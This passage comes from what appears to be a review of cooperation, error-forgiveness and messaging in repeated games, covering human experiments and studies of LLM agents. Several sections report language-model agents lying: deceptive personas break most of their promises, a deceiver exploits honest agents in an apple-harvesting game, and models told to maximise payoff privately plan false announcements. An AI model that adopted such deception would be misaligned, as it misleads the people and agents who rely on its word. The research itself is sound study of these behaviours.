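In groups of 64, selfish users dominated all three games. Cooperation almost disappeared in both the public goods game, where welfare was 4%, and the threshold game, where it was 23%. In the threshold game, constant defection by everyone would give a welfare of about 24%.

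Small groups did better partly because they differed more from one another. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four contains only collective users, who then earn high payoffs, so others want to copy them. A random group of 64 would almost never contain only collective users. Huynh and colleagues found a related effect with live models. Selection favoured the smallest contributor in a single group but could favour fair contributors when there were many groups.

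These results held when agents played more games per generation, and larger groups still did worse when imitation was much weaker or stronger. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of weaker retaliation. Because contributions were always doubled, a player got back half of its own contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64, so larger groups also gave players more reason to free-ride. An experiment could separate the two causes by raising the multiplier with group size, so that players always got back the same share of their own contributions.

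### Whether pair and group results conflict

Selection favoured different kinds of strategy in the different settings:

| Setting | What selection favoured |
|---|---|
| **Pairs, no flips** | Cooperative and neutral strategies, about equally |
| **Pairs, 10% flips** | Little on average; the starting shares largely decided the outcome |
| **Prisoner's dilemma with readable code** | Cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on which were common |
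| **Coin Game with readable code** | Payoff maximisers |
| **Anonymous groups of 4** | A mixture, with more selfish users in the threshold game |
| **Anonymous groups of 64** | Selfish strategies |

One explanation for why cooperation persisted in pairs but collapsed in groups is that the agents were playing different games. In pairs, a strategy played 1,000 rounds against one identifiable opponent, so an aggressive player lost far more from retaliation than it gained at the start. In groups, it played 20 rounds with opponents who couldn't tell who had defected, and the loss from a defection was spread across the whole group, including the defector. This explanation is simpler than Zúñiga Bolívar's suggestion that the selection process or the population size might account for the apparent tension between the two results.

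The studies also differed in their models, instructions and selection rules, so they can't show exactly how much of the gap comes from group size. A two-player version of the public goods game wouldn't allow a direct comparison either, because with doubled contributions each contributor would get its whole unit back and there would be no dilemma.

*Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016) suggests that retaliation in pairs can support cooperation in a group. The experiment placed groups averaging 39 people in a circle. After each round of a public goods game, everyone played one round of a prisoner's dilemma with each of their two neighbours. Participants cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group. When both neighbours defected against a low contributor, that person then contributed more. AI agents that share a resource and also deal with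 one another in pairs could use the same targeted retaliation, but each would have to see what its partners had contributed.

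## Messages and apologies as a way to tell errors from attacks

A forgiving rule is safe only if it can distinguish accidents from exploitation, and an opponent's moves often don't show which is which. Suppose 10% of moves flip at random and an opponent intends to defect in 10% of rounds. It will defect in 18% of rounds, and half of those defections will be accidents. A rule that filters noise from moves alone may eventually detect that 18% is more than errors alone would produce, but it can't identify which defections were accidents.

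Language-model agents can explain a defection, but they can also lie about it. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and don't bind the sender. Such messages help only if players who defected by mistake tend to send different ones from players who meant to defect. The other player can't learn anything from an apology if exploiters apologise as readily as everyone else.

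### Excuses in experiments with people

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) had 312 people play a repeated donation game in which one move in eight flipped. Players saw the other's actual move but not the intended one. In half of the sessions, each player had to send a message with every move, stating which move they had chosen. A player whose cooperation had flipped to defection could therefore report the error, but a player who had defected on purpose could falsely claim the same thing.

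| | Benefit is twice the cost | Benefit is 1.5 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended cooperation, no messages** | 33% | 25% |
| **Intended cooperation, with messages** | 44% | 21% |
| **Claimed accidents that were real** | 24% | 8% |
| **Claimed accidents that the partner forgave** | 33% | 14% |

Messages raised cooperation when cooperating was fairly rewarding. When it was less rewarding, messages didn't help, and the small drop in cooperation could be due to chance. In both games, most claims of an accident were false.

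Players dealt with the lies by checking the partner's record. In the more rewarding game, they forgave 52% of claimed accidents if the partner had cooperated in the round before, but only 16% if the partner had already used the same excuse. When a partner with a good record admitted to defecting on purpose, they forgave 29% of the time. Claiming an accident therefore helped mainly those players whose earlier moves made the claim believable.

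An earlier version of the paper, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), compares these results with an experiment that showed players each other's true intentions. Messages gave only part of the benefit of seeing true intentions, and none of it in the less rewarding game.

### Honest and deceptive agents in pairs

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, ran a similar test with copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model from Google. The copies played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and 10% of their moves flipped. Each had one of three personas:

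- A neutral agent had no instructions beyond the game itself.
- A benevolent agent cared about the other player's payoff as much as its own and didn't want to deceive, but would defend itself against exploitation.
- A deceptive agent cared more about its own payoff and could mislead the other player if that helped.

Every pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In the games with messages, each agent chose its move and then wrote one sentence, which the other agent read before the next round.

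Messages made neutral agents more forgiving. After mutual defection, they returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. A player that returns to cooperation alone earns 0, so both have to return together, and they can use messages to coordinate. In one game, two neutral agents had defected for two rounds when one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in the next round and mostly kept cooperating until the end.

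The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Neutral agents broke 1.1% and benevolent agents none. Lying did not pay, because a partner that stopped believing the promises could simply defect. The paper prints one table of payoffs per round, which fits its results for games with messages:

| Payoff to | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
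| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to these payoffs, resampling the games 2,000 times to allow for chance. With messages, a benevolent population was stable in 70% of the resamples, and selection drove out the deceptive agents. Without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86%, a deceptive one in 26% and a benevolent one in 21%.

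Selection favoured the benevolent agents, which kept their promises, even though a population of them would earn only 1.90 each, compared with 2.33 for a neutral population. They intended to cooperate only 33% of the time with messages and 28% without. Against neutral agents they earned 2.34 to the neutral agents' 1.84, which means that they did more of the exploiting.

Even 2.33 is a low score. At the same error rate and without messages, two TFT players average 2.25 and two CTFT players average 2.81. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it gave the game only a 70% chance of continuing after each round. With 10% errors, CTFT is a best reply to itself only if that chance is at least about 75%, so a self-interested agent had little reason to cooperate.

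An operator with access to a model's internal activations might be able to detect lies that its text doesn't reveal. A classifier trained on the deceptive agents' written reasoning could not tell which promises they meant to keep, while one trained on their activations identified them perfectly. But only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. The activations also came from the point where the model was stating its move, so the classifier may have detected the move itself instead of an intention to deceive. An agent dealing with another company's model couldn't run this check.

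### The same messages in a group

In a second game, four agents shared a supply of apples. In each round, an agent either harvested or cleaned. Harvesters split the available apples equally. Cleaners got no apples, but they reduced the pollution that would otherwise destroy the supply. Two cleaners per round were enough to keep pollution steady. Agents sent messages to the whole group.

Here lying paid very well. The table shows average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joined three others:

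| Group | Deceiver, no messages | Deceiver, with messages | Each other agent, no messages | Each other agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With three benevolent agents** | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| **With three neutral agents** | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned in 71% to 78% of rounds when they could read messages, compared with 62% to 63% when they couldn't, and the deceiver collected most of the extra apples. But messages protected benevolent agents from a newcomer that didn't lie. A neutral agent among three benevolent ones earned 4.03 without messages and 1.50 with them.

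The two games differ in whether a player can withhold cooperation from one partner. As in other public goods games, an agent that stops cleaning to punish a liar also hurts the two honest agents. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also blame the difficulty of holding anyone to account in a public channel, but each agent's prompt listed what every other agent had done in past rounds, so the agents could see who was free-riding. They still had no way to punish only the free-rider. This makes the problem harder than in the anonymous groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. Identifying defectors might have helped those groups, but a group like this one would also need a way to exclude a free-rider from the harvest.

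### Announcements that models plan to break

Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave some agents permission to deceive, whereas Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested models that were told only to maximise their own outcome. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. The experiment didn't flip any moves, so a broken announcement was never an accident of the kind discussed so far.

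The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in three of the games, when all five were copies of the same model:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| **Public goods** | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| **Weakest link** | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

In the diner's dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so a player who expects the others to make a full effort does best to do the same and has no reason to lie. Announcements were most reliable in the weakest-link game, much as people's messages worked better when cooperation was in their own interest.

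Most of the lies were planned. In the diner's dilemma, more than 90% of GPT's and Llama's broken announcements followed a private plan to say one thing and do another. But in a game where one player had to volunteer for everyone's benefit, only 4.5% of GPT's broken announcements followed such a plan.

A broken announcement doesn't always harm anyone. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they earned 2.99 each, close to the 3.00 from full cooperation. Honest agents also don't always cooperate. In the public goods game, GPT agents broke 97% of their announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, when they earned 5.03 each, almost exactly what they would get if nobody contributed. They had learned to announce their defections truthfully. Claude agents became honest even faster, but their payoffs rose from 5.00 to 6.07,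 out of a possible 7.50. A developer who tracks only whether agents keep their word would miss this difference in payoffs.

Mixing models left agents that believed others' announcements open to exploitation. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents in the diner's dilemma earned 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents announced that they would, but the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one. Letting Llama announce last didn't help, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. The pattern didn't hold when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents. The paper's results table shows the Llama agents well ahead in that group, at 4.38 to 1.53, but the text gives no explanation.

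### Apologies with and without payment

An apology may be more believable if the sender has to give something up to make it. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Apology to Action* with GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had ended, for example that one copy had defected while the other cooperated. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided and written, and then chose its next move. Their two experiments covered 8,640 such cases.

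Free apologies did not reliably predict cooperation. After defecting against a cooperator, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised, and then cooperated in 96% and 99% of cases, respectively. But the copies they had exploited cooperated in only 66% and 46%. Mistral apologised even when it was the victim. In all 30 such cases where the prompt gave no earlier history, both copies then defected.

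In the second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points. These are the results after one copy had defected against a cooperator, with 30 cases per model:

| Model | Apologies with payment | Both cooperated after a payment | Both cooperated after an apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 | 29 of 29 | only one case |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
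| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 | 1 of 30 | no cases |

Gemini's results suggest that a payment can persuade a victim to cooperate when an apology alone would not. Claude's results suggest the opposite, and Mistral's victims took the payment and then defected in 29 of 30 cases. The models chose when to pay, so these results can't show what effect the payments had. The prompts also said that the offender had chosen to defect, so the experiment doesn't show whether an apology can help victims tell an accident from an attack.

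Some messages recommended the wrong move. The game called cooperation "Option B" and defection "Option A". Whenever Mistral was exploited in the payment experiment, it wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust but proposed that both players choose Option A. It then chose Option A in all 30 cases. Ufeoshi and colleagues can't tell whether Mistral was trying to persuade the other player or was confused. Agents that rely on messages could avoid some of this ambiguity by using a fixed format that states whether the sender will cooperate.

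### Payment compared with contrition

CTFT also makes amends by accepting punishment, and each player loses 1 point per mistake. If the offender instead gave the victim 2.5 of the 5 points it had just earned, both would have 2.5 for that round. If they then cooperated, each would lose only half a point, because they would avoid a second round of one-sided defection.

A payment can also deter deliberate defection. When defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, any payment above 2 leaves the offender worse off than if it had cooperated. In the apology experiment, the offender had gained 2 points in two of the three payoff versions and 5 in the other. The models' average payments after exploiting a cooperator ranged from 3.5 to 5.0, which is more than a gain of 2 but at most equal to a gain of 5.

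*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a small test in which an agent made amends by giving up profit, without sending any message. Two Gemini agents each chose how much to produce, and higher total output lowered both agents' profits. They settled on the cooperative output of 3.75 each. The researchers then forced one agent up to 5.625, its most profitable betrayal, and the other retaliated by producing 5.0. When the researchers forced the offender down to 2.5, the other agent returned to 3.75.

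By direct calculation, the betrayal could have gained the offender at most 3.5 points of profit, while the cut it made as amends lost it at least 6. But Yao and colleagues show only one run of this test and did not test a smaller sacrifice or a verbal apology. Their sample prompt for another game includes instructions to match cooperation and punish exploitation, so the agent in this test may have been following similar instructions.

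### Why results from one model may not carry over

All of Tirapongprasert and colleagues' results come from one small model, and resampling its games can't show how another model would behave. The results in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) give an idea of how much models can differ. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari had four models of similar size play 19,200 ten-round games, half of them with a one-sentence message from each player before every move. The games covered four payoff structures and six background stories, and no moves flipped.

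Agents changed their moves in an average of 18.9% of rounds with messages, down from 63.8% without them. The reduction was 83 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 8 for Falcon 3 7B. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five.

Much of the average effect came from unusual behavior in two models. Without messages, 92% of Qwen's agents and 83% of Granite's changed their move after every round. Usually both players switched at the same time, which tit-for-tat players never do. The messages therefore corrected this behavior more than they cleared up misunderstandings between players. Testing only Qwen would have greatly overstated the effect of messages, while testing only Falcon might have shown almost no effect.

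### When a message can replace a shared record

CTFT needs both players to agree about who was in the wrong. A free message can't settle this with an opponent that is willing to lie. Suppose a rule forgives a defection with probability q whenever the opponent calls it an accident, and otherwise retaliates. An exploiter will always call it an accident, so the rule will respond to it exactly as GTFT would. The limits on GTFT's generosity therefore also apply to q. They are 1/3 when errors are very rare and about 0.23 when 10% of moves flip.

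An agent can accept excuses more freely if it limits their number, as the people in the donation game did when they stopped believing repeat offenders. This caps the loss, but lying still brings a small reward because an exploiter can use up its whole allowance, as it could with a noise filter like DBS.

A compulsory payment removes that reward. Suppose two agents always forgive a defection that comes with a payment of 2.5 points, and retaliate otherwise. Honest agents pay each other about equally often, so the payments cancel out over time. If errors flipped 10% of moves, each agent would average 2.89 points, as much as two unconditional cooperators and more than two CTFT players. A deliberate defector would net 2.5 points each time it exploited a cooperator. The agents would need a payment system that neither could cheat, but they wouldn't need to agree on whether a defection was an accident.

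Payment doesn't solve misread moves, because a player that cooperated has no reason to think it owes anything. Two honest agents could find the mistake by comparing what each of them saw, which they couldn't do from the moves alone. Arechar and colleagues note that game theorists have shown that communication can make more outcomes sustainable when players see different things. But a dishonest agent could defect and then claim that its partner misread the move. To guard against this, the message needs evidence that the sender can't forge, such as a receipt from whoever carried out the move.
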